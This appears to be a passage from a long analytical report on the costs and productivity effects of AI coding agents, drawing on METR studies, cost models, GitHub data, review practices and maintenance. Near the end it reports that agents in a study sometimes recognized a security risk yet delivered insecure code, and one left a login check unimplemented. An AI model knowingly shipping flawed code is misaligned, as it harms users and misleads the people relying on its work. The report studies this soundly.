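Gains are harder to find when people are new to agents or the task is unusual. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compares how engineers at a company did robotics tasks with and without agents on two days. The agent matched or beat work without AI on both days in only one task, which required highly repetitive code for robot movements the engineers already understood. Inexperience with agents was a major reason for the poor results on the other tasks. On the second day, the agents' code quality came closer to that of the engineers, but most of the gap in how well the programs worked remained.

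Measurements of coding time also leave out what people learn while writing code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents solved the first task more accurately but understood their own code less well than people who worked without agents. People who do not understand a program may lose some of the saved time when they have to change it.

Companies mostly estimate time savings by asking their developers. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports on a five-month rollout of Claude Code to 500 people, in which 89 percent of survey respondents said that it moderately or significantly improved efficiency. METR's first trial shows how far such answers can be from the truth. In the Claude Code rollout, code-related tasks took up only 30 to 40 percent of project time, so even eliminating them would have saved at most 40 percent of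 that time. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers with AI write much more code, but their releases of new software do not increase by as much.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR also measures what agents can do by themselves. An agent's task-completion time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The test has more than 100 tasks. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

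Malo and colleagues report a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4. The highest estimate, for a model released in April 2026, was 17.4 hours, about 260 times as long. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled roughly every 129 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the 17.4-hour estimate is uncertain. At a success rate of 80 percent, the same model's horizon was 3.1 hours.

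The series stops with that model, so it does not cover GPT-6 or the other models released since. METR has also used other tests. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a project of METR and the research group Epoch AI, reported evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

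A horizon of 17 hours refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A developer who gives an agent such a task saves less than 17 hours, because the developer still has to describe the task and check the result. In METR's test, a computer does the checking, and the people whose times set the scale are new to the task. A developer who knows a project well would finish sooner without an agent, so using one would save them less time.

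The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So when an agent fails a task, trying again may well waste money.

The register's 11 developer-days of coding and testing come to about 88 hours, far more than 17. But METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Much of the register consists of forms, lists and permission rules that a developer could hand to different colleagues, so by METR's count it is closer to a set of short tasks than to one long one. This may be why agents can build such applications despite the large amount of work.

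### The price of using a model

The price of getting a given result from a model has dropped very fast. Aider, an open-source coding tool, has a benchmark of programming exercises. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of them cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months.

The average fall across benchmarks is slower. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price would fall between five- and sixfold in eight months, so the Aider figure describes an unusually fast fall. Both figures compare the cost of the same result at different dates. Developers usually move to the newest model and give it harder work, so their bills can rise even as last year's results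 become much cheaper.

Agents also use far more tokens than chat does, because they reread the earlier conversation and parts of the code at every step. Research reviewed by El-Ramly (2026) in *ACEM* found that agents use roughly a thousand times as many tokens on a coding task as a model does in a chat, and that token use can differ by a factor of 30 between two runs of the same task. Providers charge by the token, but typical spending is still low. Anthropic reports that its business customers spend about $13 per developer on each day of use, a little over 1 percent of the $1,000 that a developer-day costs in the register's budget. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, however, about 6 percent of technology leaders reported spending more than $2,000 per developer per month.

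Spending on coding agents can get out of hand quickly. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a software team whose bill for agents reached $10,000 a week, enough to hire a good engineer. The team cut the bill sharply within a couple of days and kept most of its speed.

### Adding supervision and rework

The cost of agent-built software also includes the people who check it. El-Ramly proposes a successor to older estimating methods such as Boehm's COCOMO, called ACEM (the Agentic Cost Estimation Model):

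total cost = model charges + human supervision and rework + infrastructure

To get the model charges, the estimator multiplies the tokens for each task by their price and then by two correction factors. The revision factor covers repeated attempts:

revision factor = 1 + (share of results rejected × extra attempts per rejection)

The context factor accounts for the agent rereading more text as the project goes on. The cost of human supervision is the number of reviews times the length of each review times the reviewer's hourly cost. The cost of rework is the chance of a rejection times the hours a person needs to deal with one times the same hourly cost.

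El-Ramly applies this to a single form field that the program checks in the browser, such as the due date in the register. An agent writes the requirement, the code and the tests, and reviews the code. People reject 15 percent of the results, and each rejection takes 1.5 further attempts, so the revision factor is 1 + (0.15 × 1.5), or about 1.22. The context factor is 1.05. The model costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes, and the reviewer costs $30 an hour.

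| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 68,000 tokens × 1.22 × 1.05, at $2 per million | $0.17 |
| Text the model writes | 16,000 tokens × 1.22 × 1.05, at $10 per million | $0.21 |
| Review | 10 minutes at $30 an hour | $5.00 |
| Rework | 15 percent chance of 20 minutes at $30 an hour | $1.50 |
| Total | | about $6.90 |

The model accounts for 38 cents, or between 5 and 6 percent of the total, so the field would still cost $6.50 if the model were free. For small pieces of work like this, further price cuts like those Epoch AI describes would save almost nothing. A model whose work people rejected less often or could check faster would save much more.

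At $30 an hour, $6.90 buys about 14 minutes of a developer's time, so the agent is cheaper if the field would have taken longer than that by hand. For a 90 percent saving, the field would need to take about 2 hours and 20 minutes by hand, which seems long for one field, even with tests and documentation. Reviewing a whole page of fields at once would spread the ten minutes of review over more work and make a large saving easier to reach.

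Model charges make up a larger share of the cost when people check less and tasks are harder. El-Ramly's other example is a complex feature that an agent builds in about 25 steps, with one review at the end. It costs about $153, of which $35 is for the model and $117.50 for people's time. El-Ramly assumed the token counts, rejection rates and review times in both examples to illustrate the method, which has not yet been tested on real project data. The examples also leave out planning, including the time it takes to decide what the field should accept.

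There is some evidence that checking matters as much as ACEM implies. El-Ramly cites a study by Alaswad and others in which 22 developers completed 110 real tasks with LLMs. Effort depended more on human checking and manual correction than on the amount of code or the size of the task. The study used models that are now old, and better ones may need less correction.

### Budgets for teams of people and agents

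Checking code costs money, and so do the mistakes that nobody catches. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams in which developers work with eight kinds of agent, including ones that write features, fix bugs, review code and write tests. In each simulated period, the people and agents add features and introduce bugs. Reviews and tests find some of the bugs, and those still unfixed at release cost money. Developers also lose time to supervising the agents. A search program looks for the cheapest team that can keep up with the work.

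Herbold repeated this for 432 scenarios that varied the agents' ability and price, the developers' skill, the pace of the project and the cost of bugs. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone. Weaker agents gave no consistent advantage, because they needed more supervision and more of their mistakes reached users. The agents' ability therefore mattered more than their price, as in the calculation for the form field.

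In the cheapest teams, 61 percent of the money spent on agents went to finding bugs. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88 to 90 percent of their coding time fixing bugs and left nearly all new features to the agents. At realistic speeds, the teams still spent more on developers than on agents. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, but Herbold found no single budget per developer that suited every project.

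These results come from a simulation and depend on what Herbold assumed about bugs, which were the largest cost in most scenarios. A faulty reminder in the equipment register might make a camera come back a day late, while a faulty payment system could drive away a firm's customers. The register's owner could sensibly spend much less looking for bugs than Herbold's teams did, and would keep more of the saving from cheaper code.

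## Why cheaper code has not made finished software equally cheap

If an agent could code and test the equipment register without using any developer time, the other work would still take 9 of the original 20 developer-days. A firm that moved its developers to that other work could finish 2.2 registers in the time that one used to take, and no further improvement in coding would raise that number. Many firms gain less because the remaining work needs particular people who have little time to spare.

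### Bottlenecks and complementary inputs

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary stage of production, which limits output however fast the other stages become. Suppose a firm's developers write 10 pull requests a week, and the only person allowed to approve them can check 12. Coding is the bottleneck, so the firm completes 10 a week. If coding agents triple the developers' output to 30, checking becomes the bottleneck. The firm then completes 12 a week, 20 percent more than before, and the backlog grows by 18 a week.

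Code and checking are complementary inputs, which means that more of one is worth little without more of the other. In practice they are rarely as rigid as this. A reviewer with a long queue can skim, and code that arrives with good tests takes less time to check. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function, here written for code and human work:

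output = [w × code^ρ + (1 − w) × human work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Code, human work and output all start at 1, and w is the weight of code, between 0 and 1. When σ is close to 0, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as with the single reviewer. When σ is 1, each extra unit of code raises output, but by less than the one before. When σ is above 1, enough code can make up for having no human work.

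The main estimate for software is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights and the same human work as before, doubling the code gives

[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

With unlimited code, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Other elasticities give very different limits:

| Elasticity | Output with twice the code | With ten times the code | With unlimited code |
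|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when the amount of code doubles and a very large one when it grows tenfold. It mattered fairly little with autocomplete, which raised output by a smaller amount, but it can matter much more with agents, which can multiply the volume of code many times over.

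### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much extra code ends up in finished software. It combines the public record of more than 100,000 developers' work on GitHub with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, synchronous agents that work while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

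The researchers used a matched event study to compare each developer's weekly output, before and after that person first used a tool, with the output of a similar developer who had not adopted one. Developers often try new tools in busy weeks, so the comparison developer also had to be active on the matching date. The comparison data came from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many people who showed no public sign of using AI may have been using it privately.

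The table gives the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and projects are the separate code repositories a developer worked on.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
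| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

With all three tools, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Some of the extra lines probably come from wordier code, but that cannot explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Smaller commits cannot explain it either, because the average commit did not shrink.

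Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI to check that they were not simply measuring busy periods. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, compared with 109 percent after they adopted synchronous agents.

The last column adds the effects for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to those for a different group who adopted agents in 2025. The 30 percent for releases leaves out asynchronous agents, which cannot publish a release by themselves. The effect on releases also varied widely by product. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code users, while the estimates for GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Percentage gains can also look large for people who did little before. With synchronous agents, commits rose 217 percent among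 the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent among the most active.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modeling software production as a series of five steps. Developers combine lines into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Each step has its own production function, which combines the previous step's output with new human work. The researchers estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous step's output.

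These two numbers reproduce the autocomplete column quite well. If lines of code rise by 228 percent, the formula gives increases of 54 percent for files (51 measured), 30 for commits (36), 19 for pull requests (11), 13 for projects (14) and 9 for releases (10). Under the same formula, even an unlimited increase in lines of code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent.

The limit of 9.5 percent applies only to a tool that just writes lines of code. Synchronous agents have already raised releases by 20 percent, so they must be doing more than that. They summarize changes, write documentation and find the background a reviewer needs, and asynchronous agents open whole pull requests. Predictions of synchronous agents' effect based on the autocomplete numbers were much too low for files, commits and pull requests.

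The estimate of 0.25 is also rough. It relies on two numbers fitted to five data points and assumes that the elasticity is the same at every step and that human work stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylized and the exercise suggestive. The table of measured increases is much stronger evidence than the estimated elasticity.

### More apps, but no more use of them

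A release can still go unused, so the researchers also measured how many new programs appeared in four marketplaces and how much people used them. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling for years. It reached about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

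Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads in the first three months. The totals on the Apple and Google stores were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and those for Chrome extensions continued to decline. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

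They offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right. The additional apps may not be very good. An agent makes it easy to publish an app, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and learn what users want, and many may skip that work. Alternatively, users' attention and the space in search results and recommendations may be so limited that more apps would share the same number of users, even if the apps were as good as before.

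Their data also stop in early 2026, so apps had little time to find an audience, and ratings and downloads are a poor measure of a program's value to its users. The biggest gap is internal company software, which does not appear in any app store and rarely appears in a public repository. The equipment register doesn't need to attract users, because they work for the firm, which can tell them to use it. A program used by three storekeepers would count as a failure on the App Store but could still save its owner $12,000. The marketplace results are therefore weak evidence about programs like the register, though someone still has to check and release their code.

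### A company that ordered a doubling

The evidence from inside companies is about pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (got accepted into the code) within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually good because the company paid for commercial AI tools without limits on use, and many of its code repositories were new.

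The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and some other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

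The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, and by 12 percent, which is not clearly different from zero, in older ones.

Reviewers could not keep up as the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Pull requests that the company labeled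 as written by AI took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to a final decision.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, even though there was less human review. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up, because reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and developers may have given AI the safer changes.

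The company avoided the bottleneck by letting people check less. He and his colleagues could not measure what the additional code achieved, and they did not count releases or sales. They did measure spending on Claude Code, which is part of the cost. It rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, $856 a month is less than one developer-day costs in the register's budget.

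*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites Google's 2025 DORA study, which compared many organizations and found that those using more AI delivered changes faster but less reliably. This is a correlation, so AI may not be the cause.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Some of the largest increases in code come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) puts Claude's share above 90 percent in September and the increase at 45-fold. The article calls the 45-fold increase productivity, but the figure measures code contributed per engineer.

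Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial showed that such self-reports are weak evidence. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

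In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift, the factor by which AI raises a worker's output, implied by an eightfold increase in code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, and that AI helps only with code. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

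Kwa accounts for people moving their time from coding to other work. At an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited code raises output to 1.26 times its original level if people do the same amount of other work. If coding took half of everyone's time and now takes none, they can do twice as much other work, and the limit doubles to 2.52 times. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer similarly advises firms to make teams smaller and put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

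The estimate of about 2.8 hardly changes with the elasticity. If code and other work are hard to substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive to give eight times the code. At an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, twice the GitHub estimate. The GitHub estimate comes from autocomplete and the steps between a line of code and a release, whereas Kwa's comes from the whole job of an AI researcher. Kwa's figure also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

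Kwa acknowledges that that assumption is the weakest part of the analysis. Developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. People also have agents write code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies among all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code might be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

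The 45-fold increase fits the same equations less well. They give an uplift of 6.7 if the elasticity is 1 and 3.7 if it is 0.5, but an elasticity of 0.5 would require coding to be about 550 times as fast. It seems more likely that much of the new code is wordy or not very useful.

Firms outside the AI industry also struggle to value extra code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one practitioner could not put a monetary value on the additional lines and thought code volume was useful only as a warning sign. Another had seen people who looked faster individually slow down the whole team, because others had to review and maintain their code.

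### Whether agents will take over review and release

All these limits depend on people doing the later stages, and agents may take those over as well. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they already can, because they can find defects, enforce a consistent style and keep a team informed about its code more cheaply than human reviewers can. On this view, requiring a person to approve everything would delay delivery without providing a real safeguard.

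The company that ordered a doubling provides some support. Its reviewers gave many more silent approvals, which probably add little safety, and moving review to AI tools brought no visible rise in reverts. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its code. In Anthropic's test on old changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had reached users, so the tool clearly adds something to the company's earlier checks. The test does not show that the tool could replace human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and the tool might have missed.

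Other studies have found less benefit from automated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by an LLM. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company, developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

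It is also unclear how far people can trust the code that agents submit. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) reports that one developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, almost as many as the 176 written by hand in the previous three years. Project teams accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, especially for new features and bug fixes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, pull requests labeled as AI-written were accepted about as often as others of similar size, so the gap may be closing or depend on who submits them.

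A coding agent and the AI that reviews its work often come from the same provider, so they may overlook the same mistakes. People are also looking at less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The paper proposes that independent auditors regularly ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI, and stop its development if those people cannot.

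Some checks need knowledge that is not in the code or its tests. Malo and colleagues mention that a physicist supervising an agent noticed a calculation was physically invalid, although it had passed the numerical tests. They also cite a benchmark in which agents still had difficulty configuring and connecting the parts of large company systems.

For a small program such as the register, agents could plausibly do most of the review and release work soon. If they cut the cost of that work by 90 percent, as in the example for coding, the whole job would fall from about 10 developer-days to 7.4. Six of those days would go to specification and upkeep.

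## What software costs after it is released

A program's lifetime cost covers everything from specification to retirement, including checking, hosting, repairs and failures. Coding agents have mainly cut the cost of writing and testing the first version, so costs after release now make up a larger share of the total. In the equipment register's budget, upkeep takes 3 of the 20 developer-days, or 15 percent. Once an agent has cut the whole job to about 10 days, the same 3 days are about 30 percent.

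### What the money pays for

The first cost after release is hosting, which covers the computer that runs the program and the backups of its data. *Software Operations and Maintenance*, a cost-estimating guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, divides maintenance into corrective work (fixing defects that testing missed), adaptive work (keeping up with changes such as a library's security update or a new staff directory) and perfective work (adding functions that users ask for). Someone also has to answer users' questions and restore lost access.

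The last part is the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure times the loss it would cause. If the register has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking staff data or losing its loan records, and that would cost the firm $10,000, the expected cost is $100 a year. For a payment system with the same chance of a failure that would cost $5 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year.

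lifetime cost = cost up to release + years in use × (hosting + maintenance + support + expected failures per year) + cost of retirement

The register's $3,000 for upkeep over five years comes to $600 a year. After $10 a month for hosting and $100 a year for expected failures, $380 is left, enough for about three hours of a developer's time to cover all repairs, updates and questions. That may be enough in a quiet year, but a new staff directory could easily use up several years' allowance.

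### How much of the cost falls after release

The usual estimate is that maintenance takes 60 percent of software costs. Robert Glass's book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*, summarized in the blog post *Maintenance matters* (2009), gives this figure and a range of 40 to 80 percent. About 60 percent of maintenance goes to enhancements and 17 percent to correcting errors. By these averages, enhancements take 36 percent of a program's lifetime cost and error correction about 10 percent.

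The split is close to that in a much older survey. For *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (1978), Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins sent a questionnaire to 120 organizations and received 69 replies. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, by Schach, Jin and colleagues, reports that respondents attributed 60.3 percent of maintenance effort to perfective work, 18.2 percent to adaptive work and 17.4 percent to corrections. These figures are self-reported, so they may differ from records of the work.

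By Glass's averages, a register that took 17 days of work before release would need about 25 days afterwards, or about 10 without enhancements. The budget of three days is therefore optimistic, although a small program with one purpose probably needs less than the average.

Large organizations often report higher shares. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and GAO found that federal agencies typically spend about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. This is a share of one year's spending, so it depends on how many old systems the government still runs. An agency that built nothing new would spend its whole IT budget on existing systems, even if they were cheap to maintain.

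The 2017 blog post *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* presents the opposite view, that maintenance usually costs less than development. A reader objected that customers stop maintaining a program when it becomes too expensive, and that some maintenance gets recorded as customer support, either of which would make maintenance look cheaper than it is. But a program that its owner drops early does cost little to maintain, and surveys of systems still in use leave such programs out.

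All these figures come from software that people wrote by hand. Agents have been building complete programs for only about two years, so nobody can yet measure what such a program costs over ten years.

### How AI can raise or lower upkeep

An agent may write the same rule in several places. Suppose the register's overdue list, reminder emails and loss report each have their own code for deciding whether an item is overdue. The firm decides that an item due today is not overdue until closing time, and a developer has the agent correct the list, but the reminders still go out at nine in the morning on the day an item is due. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a real case of an incomplete change, in which an agent added an access check to the new part of an application and left 11 older entry points without one.

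Agents also sometimes build more than anyone needs. A request for reminder emails might produce a general notification system with several channels and a settings page. Everyone who later changes the reminders has to read through the unused code, and each library that code depends on needs updates.

The third problem arises when nobody understands the program. The storekeeper leaves after having an agent build the register. A year later, the email provider changes how programs log in, and the reminders stop. No one knows where the register runs or which account it uses. An agent can read the code, but the code probably doesn't include the name of the person who pays for the server.

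Agents can also make upkeep cheaper. A developer who has never seen the register can ask an agent which parts of the program change a due date. Before the firm raises the 30-day limit, the agent can write tests of the register's current behavior, so the developer can see whether the change breaks anything else. When a security fix for a library comes out, an agent can install it, run the tests and repair any code the new version breaks. Developers often put off such updates because they are dull and add nothing users notice.

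The updates and tests are the kind of work agents already do most. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied pull requests in 489 popular Python projects and found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks. It also compared 2,275 agent-written pull requests with 2,275 written by people and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and on some measures less likely. Project maintainers had accepted all of these changes, so the result doesn't extend to code that nobody reviewed.

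### What happened to projects that adopted AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how open-source projects changed after they adopted the code editor Cursor. The study compared month-to-month changes in 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not. It measured quality with a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The tool counts warnings about likely problems and scores complexity by how hard the code is to follow.

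*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, and another 117 had already used an AI code editor. The table gives the average change after adoption, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

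| Measure | Cursor adopters | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | +36%* | +3% |
| Lines added | +29%* | +77%* | −6% |
| Warnings | +30%* | +18%* | +19% |
| Complexity | +42%* | +35%* | +43%* |
| Duplicated lines | +7% | +8% | −1% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Agents raised output for longer when they were a project's first AI tool. The share of duplicated lines did not rise significantly in any group, so duplicated logic may be a smaller problem than people fear. However, the tool used to measure duplication counts only near-identical blocks and would miss one rule written in three different ways.

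Much of the extra complexity came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size and pace of work, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9 percent increase in complexity. They also estimated that projects slow down as complexity and warnings build up. But complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent to cancel Cursor's whole gain in speed, and the measured rise was 42 percent. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less.

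In the agent study, complexity in projects that already used an AI editor was rising unusually fast two months before the first agent's pull request, so the agents cannot have caused all of the increase. Neither study covers 2026 models.

### What became of the problems AI introduced

Projects may clean up after an AI tool, so Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual problems over time. They collected 302,579 commits that carried the mark of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit to see which problems it had added, and then looked for the same problems in the project's latest version. (The count that people often quote, 304,362 commits with about 24 percent of the problems remaining, comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

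About 9 percent of the commits added at least one problem, and together they added 484,366. Of these, 89.3 percent were code smells, such as unused variables, which make a program harder to understand or change but don't make it fail. Another 6.0 percent were errors in how the program works, and 4.7 percent were security problems. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7 percent remained in the latest versions. The share was 22.8 percent among those more than nine months old, so problems that survived the first few months mostly stayed.

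The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they introduced more functional errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 problems by hand, about 14 percent were false alarms. They had no comparison group of human commits because they could not be sure which developers had worked without AI, so the 22.7 percent doesn't show that AI-written problems last longer than human-written ones.

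### Security in applications that nobody reads

The projects in those studies have maintainers who look at code. Deng and colleagues instead studied applications built almost entirely by AI. They found 9,041 on GitHub in which Claude Code or Lovable, a tool for building applications by chat, accounted for the first commit and at least 90 percent of all commits and lines. The median application had about 8,250 lines, and its commits spanned just over eight days. The researchers ran four AI audits for security flaws on a random sample of 200 applications that were live on the internet. They then removed duplicate findings, tested whether each flaw was exploitable and had two people confirm it.

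The 200 applications had 1,186 confirmed flaws, and 182 applications had at least one. Two thirds of the flaws were critical or high in severity. The most common kind, broken access control, lets people see or change records that they shouldn't, and it affected 64 percent of the applications. Over half of the flaws arose because the agent did not follow ordinary security rules, such as checking permissions on the server, that the request had apparently not mentioned. In one application, the login page accepted any password because the agent had left the check for later. The smallest applications, with up to 5,000 lines, had about two flaws each.

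There is no matching figure for small applications built by people, so the study does not show how much AI contributed to the flaws. The flaws matter to a firm that puts such an application online, whatever their cause.

The researchers then recreated the situations that had led to 70 of the flaws and had an agent redo each task three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows six of the conditions.

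| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Middle model (GPT-5.6 Terra), short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request has detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The strongest model was no safer than the middle one. Adding a few words about production to the instructions more than halved the number of flaws. Detailed technical instructions made security worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and relied less on its own judgment. In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw returned, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

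Asking for security can add to upkeep. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build 400 web applications from 100 descriptions, 30 of them for small record-keeping services much like the register. Half the requests included an extra paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners reported about 20 possible problems per application without the paragraph and 13 to 14 with it. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

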